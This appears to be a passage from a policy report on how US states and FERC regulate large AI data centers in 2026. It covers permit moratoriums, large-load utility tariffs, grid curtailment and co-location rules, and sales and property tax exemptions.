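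The legislature could in theory override a veto with the votes of two-thirds of the members of each house, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members. Best Law Firms gives the June votes as 44-16 and 102-39, which would be just enough if nobody changed sides, but a newly elected legislature takes over in January. For now, a developer planning a 30 MW data center can apply for permits but can't know whether the threshold will drop to 20 MW before DEC decides.

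### Texas: grid connections first, then permits

The pause in Texas was a response to demand for electricity. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a nonprofit that runs most of the state's grid, had requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times the highest demand it has ever served. About 90% were for data centers. On August 3, 2026, Governor Abbott (2026) wrote to ERCOT and its regulator, the Public Utility Commission, ordering them to audit every data center in the connection process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward".

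The letter has no megawatt threshold, end date or exemption for research or education. The audit covers ownership, power and water use, tax breaks and effects on neighbors, and ERCOT must refuse to connect any project that fails to comply with it.

Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) reports that ERCOT immediately postponed "Batch Zero", a combined review of large projects already in its queue, which had been due to classify them on August 7. The firm could not yet tell whether the audit covered only that group or the whole queue, or whether a project that passed could proceed before the others had finished. The press release, Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), is more direct than the letter on the last point, requiring the agencies to complete the audit before any data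 center project moved forward.

In mid-August, grid officials told the commission that they would audit about 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers (ABC13 Houston, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). These projects accounted for 200 gigawatts of future demand, more than twice the grid's record peak but less than half of the total in the queue. By September 14, ERCOT was planning to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026). It aimed to finish by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

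The August letter did not affect data centers already connected to the grid or projects in El Paso and other parts of Texas that ERCOT's grid doesn't serve. It also did not affect developers who generated all their power on site, since they didn't need a grid connection.

Abbott closed much of this gap on September 21 by ordering TCEQ to stop issuing permits for data centers. A campus that runs on its own gas turbines doesn't need ERCOT, but it usually needs an air permit. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) quotes Abbott's letter as saying that "TCEQ will issue no permits sought by data center projects" until two audits were complete, ERCOT's and a separate one by the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply. Abbott reasoned that TCEQ would need the audits' findings when it considered future applications.

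On paper, this was broader than New York's order, which covers only discretionary permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. It also mattered more on unincorporated land, because few Texas counties can zone and the grid connection and environmental permits are the main approvals a government can withhold there.

The permit pause lasted about eight weeks. Abbott lost his reelection bid on November 3, and by November 17 TCEQ had resumed reviewing data center permits, according to Foxhall's *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (2026). *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (Focal News, 2026) adds that ERCOT had completed its audit and that TCEQ had already approved a major permit for SpaceX. Focal News is a minor outlet, and other coverage has not confirmed either detail. If ERCOT has finished its audit, the main condition in the August letter has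 been met, and data centers could start moving through the connection process again.

Another pause may follow, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged to reinstate a moratorium once she is governor, Focal News reports. She has also called for a moratorium until the legislature meets in January 2027 to pass "real protections so Texans can have a seat at the table", as Foxhall (2026) reported in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*. The legislature convenes on January 12, a week before she takes office, so only Abbott could have kept a pause going for that period.

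Abbott imposed his pause through an August letter, which gave it a weaker legal footing than a statute would have. ERCOT still planned to ask the Public Utility Commission on August 20 to excuse it for missing the August 7 date for Batch Zero. Two weeks before the letter, the commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, had called on the legislature to give the agencies more authority over data centers. Lawmakers could now grant that authority or pass a moratorium themselves.

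### Maine's veto and the projects already underway

Maine nearly had a statewide pause before either of them. Its legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on data centers above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). Mills said she would support the bill only if it exempted a data center already under contract (Good Good Good, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul establishes the nation's first statewide moratorium*).

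So a statewide moratorium failed because of one project. A pause that stops projects already underway, as Trenton's vote did to Prologis, is more likely to bring lawsuits and political trouble than one that applies only to new projects. It is hard to decide fairly which projects to exempt. Exempting every project with a signed contract might spare most of the construction that prompted the moratorium, since contracts are signed early. Exempting only projects that have begun construction, as New York's bill does, leaves developers at risk for longer and gives them a reason to rush to break ground.

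After the veto, the decision in Maine stayed with its towns, and some have since adopted their own moratoriums. Jones Day counts at least 15 other states where lawmakers or officials have introduced or considered moratoriums or similar restrictions. Ohio and Illinois have paused tax breaks, which makes new data centers more expensive but doesn't prohibit building them.

For compute governance, the pauses in New York and Texas are evidence that a governor can hold up new AI data centers across a state within days, without waiting for a legislature. They are less promising for controlling what AI companies do now. A company can keep training models in a data center that is already running, and apart from New York's exemptions, a 60 MW site for storing videos faces the same permit pause as a 60 MW site for training AI. A pause can also end quickly. TCEQ resumed issuing permits as quickly as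 it had stopped.

| Measure | Instrument | Threshold | Duration | Exemptions | Effect on existing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, July 14, 2026 | Executive order pausing discretionary state environmental permits | 50 MW or more, consumed or possible | Until the impact statement is finished; Hochul expects about a year | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care; applications complete before July 14; local and ministerial approvals | They keep operating, but large expansions may have to wait |
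| New York, passed June 4, 2026 | Bill halting all DEC approvals; on its way to the governor on December 2 | Peak demand of 20 MW or more | One year from taking effect | Public research facilities; projects already under construction | Permit renewals and modifications continue; some new duties would apply |
| Texas, August 3, 2026 | Governor's letter pausing grid approvals | None | Until the audit is complete; ERCOT aimed for December | None by size or purpose; projects that don't use ERCOT's grid are outside it | Sites already connected keep operating |
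| Texas, September 21, 2026 | Governor's letter pausing TCEQ permits | None | About eight weeks; reviews had resumed by November 17 | None by size or purpose | Sites keep the permits they have |
| Maine, vetoed April 2026 | Bill for a statewide moratorium | Above 20 MW | 18 months | None for the project already under contract, which led to the veto | None, because it never took effect |

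## Who supplies the electricity, and who can order it cut?

Most data centers buy electricity from a local utility, as households do, at prices approved by a state commission. But a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts also affects power plants and transmission lines in other states, which fall under federal law. Since 2025, state and federal governments have been writing rules for these customers, mostly about who pays for the equipment that serves them and who loses power first in a shortage.

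### Where federal authority stops

The Federal Power Act divides the regulation of electricity between the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, which are sales of power for resale. States regulate local distribution lines, the siting of power plants, and retail sales to the customers who use the power. Suppose a gas plant in Pennsylvania sells power to an Ohio utility, which resells it to a data center. FERC regulates the first sale and the high-voltage lines that carry the power, and Ohio regulates the second sale.

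In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the transmission system and the wholesale market but doesn't own the lines. The largest is PJM Interconnection, which covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio and New Jersey. FERC approves PJM's tariff, which contains its prices and rules. Each utility also has a retail tariff, which its state commission approves. A data center in Ohio is therefore affected by both tariffs, even if it deals only with its utility.

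Most of Texas is different because ERCOT's grid lies within the state and has few links to its neighbors. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) treats wholesale sales inside ERCOT as outside interstate commerce, so Texas regulates both wholesale and retail sales there. FERC keeps some powers in the region, including over reliability standards, but Governor Abbott could halt grid connections in August without conflicting with a federal tariff.

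Large data centers complicate this division because many buy power at retail, which states regulate, but connect directly to transmission lines, which FERC regulates. In October 2025 the Department of Energy argued that FERC had authority over these connections and proposed national rules for customers of 20 MW or more, who would pay the full cost of any grid upgrades they caused. According to the law firm White & Case's guide *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, the department acknowledged that FERC had historically avoided claiming this authority. State regulators opposed the proposal, and the law firm Pillsbury warned that a national rule could preempt state rules on how large customers connect and who pays for the upgrades.

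### What a data center promises its utility

A utility may have to build substations and lines years before a data center opens, and the utility recovers the cost through customers' bills over decades. If the data center never opens, or uses half the power it asked for, other customers may have to pay the remaining cost. Large-load tariffs are meant to prevent this, and most rely on five clauses.

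In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and other parts of the state. The tariff covers new data centers above 25 MW and sets contracts of up to 12 years, including up to four years in which the customer builds up to full use.

The third clause is the minimum bill, which requires AEP Ohio's data center customers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. Suppose a customer reserves 200 MW and never draws more than 100 MW. It must still pay for 170 MW, which is 70 MW more than it uses. At an illustrative price of $10 per kilowatt per month, it owes $1.7 million a month instead of $1 million, or $8.4 million more over a year. If it drew 180 MW, it would be above the minimum and would pay for 180 MW.

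Ohio's minimum charge applies only to the power lines. The state has separated power generation from its utilities, so a data center there can buy its energy from a competing supplier. In Virginia, Dominion Energy owns both power plants and power lines, and its minimum charge covers both.

| Utility | Threshold | Contract length | Minimum bill | Amount owed if a customer reserves 200 MW and uses 100 MW |
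|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | Above 25 MW | Up to 12 years, including a ramp-up of up to 4 | 85% | Wires charges on 170 MW |
| Indiana Michigan Power | 70 MW at one site | 12 years after a ramp-up of up to 5 | 80% | Demand charges on 160 MW |
| Dominion Energy Virginia, from 2027 | 25 MW | 14 years | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | Wires charges on 170 MW and generation charges on 120 MW |

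The fourth clause requires collateral, such as a bank's letter of credit, from customers who can't show they are financially strong. The utility's customer may be a special-purpose company that owns one unfinished building, and a 12-year promise from such a company isn't worth much if the project fails. The fifth clause lets AEP Ohio charge an exit fee if a developer cancels the project or can't meet its contractual obligations.

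AEP Ohio had requests for more than 30 gigawatts of data center connections before the tariff, and about 13 gigawatts remained a few months afterward. Many of the missing requests were probably speculative, since a developer looking for the fastest connection may apply to several utilities for one project. Some may have been real projects that the new terms made too expensive, and the totals don't show how many there were of each.

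These tariffs only partly protect other customers. A 12-year contract may expire long before the equipment is paid off. Data centers can also raise wholesale power prices across a region, which a minimum bill for wires does not prevent. But Pillsbury points out that new demand can lower other customers' bills where the grid needed upgrades anyway. A 2025 Minnesota statute requires utilities to assign the cost of infrastructure for large data centers to the data centers themselves instead of spreading it across households and small businesses.

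In March 2026 several large companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a similar promise by signing the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to build, bring or buy the generation they need, and to pay for the power and grid upgrades built for them whether or not they use the electricity. The pledge is voluntary, so it matters most where a state puts the same terms into a tariff that the utility can enforce.

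### When Texas can cut a data center's power

Texas's Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers emergencies as well as costs. It applies in ERCOT's region, mainly to customers seeking a new or expanded connection for a site of 75 MW or more. The Public Utility Commission can lower that threshold. Because the law defines customers by electricity demand, it covers bitcoin mines as well as AI data centers.

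When a customer applies, the law requires it to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site and disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state. It must also report its backup generators, because ERCOT may need them later.

If a shortage is coming and ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can direct utilities, after reasonable notice, to make certain large customers either run their backup generators or reduce their use. This applies to customers whose generators can meet at least half of their demand. A 300 MW campus with 200 MW of generators could start them and take 200 MW less from the grid while keeping every computer running.

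If that isn't enough, ERCOT can order utilities to shed load, which means disconnecting customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Large customers that connect after December 31, 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power at this stage. The utility is supposed to coordinate the cut with the customer where it can, and the law exempts some critical industrial and natural gas facilities. Campuses connected before 2026 don't have to install the equipment, but they can still lose power in a wider outage.

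SB 6 also creates a voluntary program in which ERCOT pays large customers to reduce demand after at least 24 hours' notice. An operator in the middle of a long training run might accept, since it can save its progress and resume the next day. Cutting power use is harder for an operator serving users in real time, unless it can move the work to another site.

In Texas, ERCOT orders the cut and the local utility carries it out. They can do this for the sake of the grid, but SB 6 gives neither of them authority to ask what a data center is computing, or to switch it off because a model is dangerous.

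The federal government also has a power that, like ERCOT's, depends on an electricity emergency, and it applies in Texas too. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the Secretary of Energy to temporarily order changes in how companies generate and deliver electricity. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Department of Energy used this power to let grid operators, including ERCOT, call on backup generators at data centers.

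### Data centers next to power plants

A developer can also build a data center beside a power plant and connect it on the plant's side of the grid connection, which lawyers call co-location. This may save years of waiting for new transmission lines, and on a normal day the electricity may not pass through the public grid at all. But if the plant shuts down unexpectedly, the data center may need hundreds of megawatts from elsewhere.

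PJM's tariff was unclear about who should pay for the grid under co-location. Ordinary customers pay for transmission based on how much power they draw at times of peak demand. Under PJM's older rules for on-site generation, a customer using 200 MW, with 150 MW supplied by its own generators, could pay as if it used 50 MW, even though it relied on the grid for backup.

On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's tariff was unjust and unreasonable, the legal standard it must meet to make a grid operator change its rules. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) required whoever buys transmission for a co-located data center, usually a utility or power supplier, to choose among three services.

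Suppose a 300 MW data center sits beside a plant that normally supplies all of its power. With ordinary network service, PJM plans the grid to supply all 300 MW if the plant fails. With "firm contract demand" service, the buyer might reserve only 100 MW, and if the plant failed, the data center would have to cut the other 200 MW or supply it some other way. With "non-firm" service, PJM supplies power only when the grid has spare capacity. Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers* explains that PJM has no obligation to serve demand beyond these limits. A customer that wants full network service can start with interim non-firm service while grid upgrades are under way.

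The buyer must pay for two shared services whichever option it chooses. One balances supply and demand from moment to moment, and the other restarts the grid after a blackout. FERC reasoned that a co-located data center benefits from a stable grid even on days when it draws no power from it.

In June 2026 FERC settled the rates and terms of the new services and revised part of its December ruling. In one reversal, it decided that customers with their own generators should also have an alternative to full network service (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*, 2026). FERC still objected to the old practice of subtracting on-site generation. According to the National Law Review, it accepted a 50 MW threshold for limiting that practice and excluded backup power from the threshold.

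The orders left most state powers unchanged. States still decide where power plants go and who may sell electricity at retail, as Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* points out. In a state that gives its utility a monopoly on retail sales, a plant owner might win federal approval for the connection but still be barred from selling power to the data center next door.

### Six proceedings instead of one national rule

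FERC answered the Department of Energy's broader proposal on June 18, 2026. It had collected more than 3,500 pages of comments, but it didn't issue a national rule. It opened a separate proceeding for each of the six regional grid operators it regulates and gave them 60 days either to defend their tariffs or to explain how they would fix them. (These are known as show-cause orders.)

FERC defined a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 MW at a single site, connects at more than 69 kilovolts and is not co-located with a power plant. In its order to PJM, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for interstate transmission to serve such customers. The studies determine what new equipment the grid needs, and the cost of that equipment goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates. States would continue to control the terms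 of retail sales, the choice of retail suppliers and the siting and construction of data centers.

FERC wanted the studies done in 60 to 90 days, down from about nine months in some regions. It also wanted buyers of transmission to commit to a minimum payment, backed by credit, so that other customers would not pay for lines to a data center that never opened. Collateral a data center has already posted with its utility could count toward this commitment, so that federal and state rules would not require collateral twice for the same risk.

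Under the orders, large customers could also be monitored and controlled in new ways. White & Case lists hourly demand forecasts, live power readings and remote disconnection equipment installed at the customer's expense.

FERC's approach avoided an immediate fight over its authority. In Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026), analysts said the orders shielded the agency from litigation for now. Commissioner Lindsay See stressed the states' role in *Commissioner See's Remarks on Large Load Show Cause Orders* (2026). But Commissioner David LaCerte urged states to act quickly on their own tariffs and said that FERC might use more of its authority: "we will not hesitate to do so if our hand is forced".

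Six proceedings allow for regional differences, but a company with campuses in several regions has to take part in several cases, and identical data centers could end up with different terms. White & Case also question whether comments gathered for a national rule are enough evidence to overturn a particular operator's tariff. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states thought the PJM order failed to settle who should pay for upgrades to the wider network.

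Only two of the five largest AI campuses, New Carlisle in Indiana and Prometheus in Ohio, are in regions the orders cover, both in PJM. Stargate Abilene is in ERCOT's region, and the utilities serving Colossus 2 in Tennessee and Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia don't belong to a regional grid operator. FERC left its national proceeding open, so it could still write rules for some utilities outside the six regions.

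### Who goes first in a shortage?

PJM has the most reason to worry about shortages. It expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them. Its independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to declare that PJM could refuse large customers it couldn't serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

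PJM then planned to start taking offers for backup supplies on September 30, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*. PJM delayed the purchase.

PJM also proposed that when supplies ran short, power could be cut to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. This would have rewarded data centers that paid for new power plants and protected other customers from those that didn't. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the proposal, finding that the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

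The ruling left the question largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). PJM can still order utilities to reduce demand in an emergency, but the utilities generally choose which customers to disconnect. A state that wants data centers disconnected first would need to arrange this through its own laws or retail tariffs, as Texas has partly done. PJM's states share the same power shortage but could easily adopt different rules.

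The grid operators filed proposals in mid-November. PJM proposed studying requests from large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had wanted for large-load studies, although PJM's review would also cover new power plants. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers who bring their own capacity, and making costs more transparent.

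Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five operators that had filed responses with FERC by November 19. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter article *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, reported that all six filed between November 13 and 19. The sixth may have filed too late for Patel's article. FERC originally asked for responses by August 17 but let operators request up to 90 more days, and the November dates suggest that most got the full extension.

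The operators submitted these proposals under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which lets them design their own changes and ask FERC to accept them. FERC normally has 60 days to act, so decisions are due around mid-January 2027 unless it asks for more information. If it rejects a proposal, it can still impose its own terms through the June proceedings, but it would first have to prove that the existing tariff is unreasonable.

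### Leaving the grid

Some developers would rather generate their own power than wait for a grid connection, which Pillsbury estimates takes four to seven years for AI data centers. A campus with its own gas plant might have power in three to six years, a smaller improvement than the idea's popularity suggests. If the system never connects to the interstate grid, state energy regulators have sole jurisdiction over it.

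How state law treats a power plant that supplies a data center depends mostly on who owns the plant. A company can usually generate electricity for its own use. But if a second company owns the plant and sells the power to the data center, many states treat the seller as a public utility. The seller may then need the state commission's approval, or be unable to operate because the local utility has the exclusive right to serve the area.

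Several states have loosened these rules. Pillsbury says that North Dakota, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming let data centers use gas plants on or near their sites, while California, Colorado, New Jersey and Virginia are more favorable to hybrid systems using renewable power. A 2025 Utah law lets customers adding 100 MW or more of demand buy from suppliers other than their utility under certain conditions. The same year, New Hampshire exempted off-grid electricity providers from most utility regulation.

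These laws don't exempt developers from other requirements. Depending on the state, a gas plant may need approval for its site, water use or noise, as well as an air permit, which data centers in Texas couldn't get during Abbott's pause.

Leaving the grid puts a campus beyond most of the curtailment powers in this area of law. ERCOT can't order a utility to disconnect it, and a large-load tariff can't set its minimum bill. But without the grid as backup, the developer needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance, and Pillsbury warns that lenders may hesitate to finance a power plant that could lose its only customer.

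A data center and its power plant can be in different states. Gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, help power Colossus 2, a few miles away in Memphis, Tennessee, so Mississippi regulators decide on the turbines' air permits.

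## What do states give data centers through taxes, and what do they ask in return?

States and localities can tax the equipment a data center buys, the property it owns and the electricity it uses. Most states waive sales tax on the equipment for companies that promise investment and jobs, and many localities reduce the property tax. These breaks cost little when data centers were small, but in several states they now cost more than $1 billion a year. In 2026, some governors and legislatures began to withdraw them.

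### Why a tax on servers matters so much

A sales tax is a percentage of the price of goods. A "use tax" applies the same percentage to goods a company buys elsewhere and brings into the state, so ordering servers from another state doesn't avoid the tax.

An insurance agency pays little of this tax because it spends most of its money on staff. An AI data center has few employees, and servers and networking equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost of building and equipping it. According to Walczak's *State Taxation of Data Centers*, this equipment is usually replaced every five to six years for cloud computing and often every three for AI, while the building and its electrical systems can last more than 20.

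A company that installed $10 billion of servers in Texas, enough for about 385 MW of IT power on Epoch AI's figures, would owe $625 million in state sales tax at the 6.25% rate if it had no exemption. If it replaced every server at the same price every three years, it would make seven purchases over 20 years, including the first, and owe about $4.4 billion in total. With a six-year cycle, it would make four purchases and owe $2.5 billion.

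Replacement servers also account for much of the tax revenue at stake in Washington State. Lawmakers there ended the exemption for these servers, and the governor's office expects the change to raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the remaining exemption, which covers servers and installation labor for new data centers, and expects that to raise a little over $25 million (Robinson 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*).

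### What companies promise

Texas's exemption covers servers, software, cooling systems and emergency generators, as well as electricity, which most states' exemptions leave out. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes two tiers, and the larger one also requires the company to reserve 20 MW of transmission capacity. Virginia and Illinois set similar conditions in their statutes.

| State | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs | Required pay | Duration |
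|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, above 100,000 square feet | $200 million over five years | 20 | 120% of the area's median | Up to 15 years |
| Texas, above 250,000 square feet | $500 million | 40 | 120% of the area's median | Up to 20 years |
| Virginia | $150 million | 50, or 10 in distressed areas | 150% of the local average | To 2035, or to 2040 or 2050 for operators that invest $35 billion or $100 billion and create more jobs |
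| Illinois | $250 million over five years | 20 | 120% of the county median | Up to 20 years |

AI companies can easily meet these minimums. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, a campus with 13 MW of IT power would cost $500 million. If the company with $10 billion of servers created only the 40 jobs that Texas requires, the first round of tax relief would be worth $15.6 million per job.

Some states require less. Mississippi requires a $20 million investment and 20 jobs, and also exempts the data center's earnings from income tax, according to the consultancy BDO's *Sales Tax Incentives for Data Centers*. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that New York has no minimum investment. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), an anti-monopoly group, notes that Indiana's benefits can last 50 years and that Wisconsin's have no time limit.

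Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that studies business subsidies, found no state that capped the exemption for a single company or for the whole industry. Its report, *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), calls approval "virtually automatic", because legislatures wrote most of the eligibility rules when data centers were much smaller.

A company that breaks its promises may have to pay the tax it avoided. In Texas, a company can use the exemption immediately but has five years to deliver the investment and jobs. By July 2026, the state comptroller's office had audited 20 of 138 qualified data centers and found six in breach. At least four had created too few jobs, one was too small, and one reported that its required power agreement had fallen through. All six must pay the sales tax they avoided. These 20 may not be representative of the other 118, many of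 which haven't reached their five-year deadline.

### Is the exemption a subsidy?

Good Jobs First calls the sales tax exemption for data centers a subsidy. Data centers are the final users of their servers, so they would normally pay sales tax on them, like anyone else who buys a computer.

Defenders of the exemptions say sales tax shouldn't apply to data center equipment. A sales tax is supposed to fall on consumers, and taxing a company's equipment adds a hidden cost to whatever the company sells. States already exempt most manufacturing machinery for this reason. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that data centers needed a separate exemption only because the legal definitions of machinery didn't cover their equipment.

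This is a reasonable argument for exempting business equipment generally. It is a weaker defense of existing law in a state that taxes a hospital's or a shop's computers but not a data center's. Walczak, a senior fellow at the Tax Foundation think tank, also dislikes tying the exemption to jobs or investment, because a neutral tax would treat every business alike. But those conditions give the state something in return for the revenue it gives up.

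Repeal would make some states much more expensive than others. Among the 12 locations Walczak compared, only Santa Clara County, California, taxed server purchases. A model $1 billion data center there would owe about $73 million in sales tax in its first year.

### Property tax and the local bargain

Counties and cities often have a different interest from the state's because many of them tax a data center's equipment every year as personal property, on top of its land and buildings. In Walczak's model, Loudoun County, Virginia, collects about $8.5 million a year from the equipment of an established $1 billion data center, more than four times what it collects from the real estate. New servers sustain this revenue because the county taxes them on half their value in the first year and on less each year after that. Columbus, Ohio, collects nothing on equipment because Ohio abolished the tax.

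Local governments can give up part of this revenue through an abatement, which reduces or cancels the tax for a set period. They can also accept a payment in lieu of taxes. A public authority typically takes legal title to the site, which removes it from the tax rolls, and leases it back to the company for annual payments. The company may still pay millions, but the amount depends on a negotiation instead of the ordinary tax rate.

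In Georgia, development authorities regularly abate the tax on equipment for up to 10 years. In a review of a few Atlanta-area projects cited by the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts (2025), a typical complex worth more than $2 billion would have owed $33.6 million in property tax without abatements. Local governments abated $5.9 million of this, or about 18%, and collected nearly $28 million. Property tax abatements have been more generous in Oregon, where Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta received $616 million between 2016 and 2025.

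A county can gain tax revenue from a data center while the state loses it. Walczak reports in *Sales tax exemption isn't a subsidy but a common shield* that Microsoft pays about $20 million a year in taxes on its site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, making it Racine County's largest taxpayer. Wisconsin's fiscal bureau estimates that the state will forgo $1.5 billion in sales tax on four data center projects during construction and $269 million a year afterward.

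A state sales tax exemption usually waives local sales tax too, and local governments have no vote on it. Georgia's localities expect to lose $1.1 billion in 2026. *Georgia's building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a watchdog's warning that tax breaks could cost the state's schools hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What the exemptions cost

Good Jobs First updated its figures in 2026, in a release that AutoInformed reposted. The figures come mostly from state budget documents and cover different periods, so they give only a rough ranking.

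| State | Estimated cost | Period and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion | Fiscal 2026, state and local; approaching $3 billion in 2027 |
| Virginia | Nearly $2 billion | Fiscal 2025, state and local |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion | 2025, up from $555 million in 2024 |
| Texas | $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2026 |
| Indiana | $655 million | Total as of 2025; Amazon received more than 83% of the 2025 benefit |

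Sources often give a larger figure for Texas, $3.3 billion. Ruddock cites it as a Good Jobs First projection, and Warner and Thornton (2026), in *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk*, report the same amount from the comptroller's testimony. It probably covers two years, because the comptroller's annual forecasts rise from $1.3 billion in 2026 to just under $1.8 billion in 2030, and the state's published two-year estimate was $3.2 billion. Fortune (2026) reported an unrelated estimate, also $3.3 billion, of the tax breaks for a single project, Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana.

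State analysts usually estimate the cost of an exemption by forecasting how much exempt equipment data centers will buy and multiplying by the tax rate. Those purchases are hard to predict. In February 2023, the Texas comptroller's office expected the state's exemption to cost about $130 million in fiscal 2025. In January 2025, it raised that estimate to $1 billion. The office's chief revenue estimator told senators in July 2026 that the next estimate would be "significantly higher" because about 10 more data centers were likely to qualify each month.

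Cost estimates also depend on how a state calculates them. Virginia first estimated that its tax break cost $81 million in fiscal 2022, then raised the figure to $411 million after changing its method. Illinois has companies report their savings, but it stopped publishing an annual total in fiscal 2023. Fourteen states publish no comprehensive annual figure, and Texas keeps each company's savings secret as competitive business information.

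These totals measure the tax a state waived, which may be more than it lost. If the exemption attracts a data center, the state collects some income tax and other taxes from the project. Virginia's legislative auditor estimated that each dollar of forgone revenue brought back about 48 cents in state revenue, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That return depends on how many data centers would have come without the exemption.

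The industry mostly responds by pointing to this other revenue. According to The Texas Tribune, a study commissioned by the Data Center Coalition found that Texas data centers generated $3.2 billion in other state and local taxes in 2024. The state expected the exemption to cost about that much over two years. But the total includes sales taxes from data centers that hadn't qualified for the exemption, and Texas would have collected some of the rest without the exemption.

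Nathan Jensen, who studies economic development at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that a state could repeal its exemption, lose half the investment and still be better off. In the $10 billion example, Texas would collect $312.5 million on the remaining half instead of nothing. This holds for the state's sales tax, but a county that lost the other half would also lose the property tax on it.

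### The retreat in 2026

By late July, lawmakers had introduced bills in 25 states to end or limit sales tax exemptions for data centers, and six had passed, according to testimony from Every Texan (2026), a left-leaning policy group. Maine was the only state to have repealed all its data center tax breaks. Arizona passed a pause on new applications from July 1, 2026 until June 30, 2029. The Pennsylvania House voted in June to revoke the state's exemption (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry*, 2026).

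Ohio's legislature tried to repeal the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers in 2025, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal, citing jobs and construction work (News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*). In May 2026, after reports of the exemption's soaring cost, he acted without a new law, telling the state's Tax Credit Authority to pause new requests while a legislative committee studied the industry. The authority still approved two projects it was already considering, according to MultiState.

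A dispute over the tax break then blocked a bill to regulate data centers in the Ohio legislature in June, according to Donaldson's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). In November a bipartisan Senate bill to stop new exemptions got its first hearing, but it is unlikely to pass, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026). The pause depends on DeWine's instruction, and he leaves office in January 2027.

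Illinois Governor JB Pritzker paused his state's incentives from July 1, after legislators failed to pass his plan to keep data centers' energy costs off residents' bills. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026) quotes him saying that data centers were asking "too much for too little in return". He planned to push for the energy measures again in the November session. The House speaker had said that a bill to pause the incentives had far too little support to pass, so the pause, like Ohio's, depends on the governor.

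Virginia kept its exemption but added a tax on the electricity that data centers use. The state Senate wanted to repeal the exemption, while Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats argued that repeal would amount to breaking a contract (E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). The legislature passed the compromise on June 22. Spanberger supported it and pledged to sign a budget by June 30, according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). The electricity tax is harder to avoid than a sales tax, because a company can delay replacing its servers but needs electricity to run them.

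New York still had its exemption in September, two months after the governor paused environmental permits. Texas could make the largest change next. Senator Joan Huffman, who chairs the finance committee, plans to file a bill in 2027 to reform or repeal the exemption. Senators have also discussed whether to keep honoring exemptions that companies already hold, which Warner and Thornton call a serious risk for the industry. (Their law firm founded a trade association for Texas data centers.)

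### The exemption as a contract

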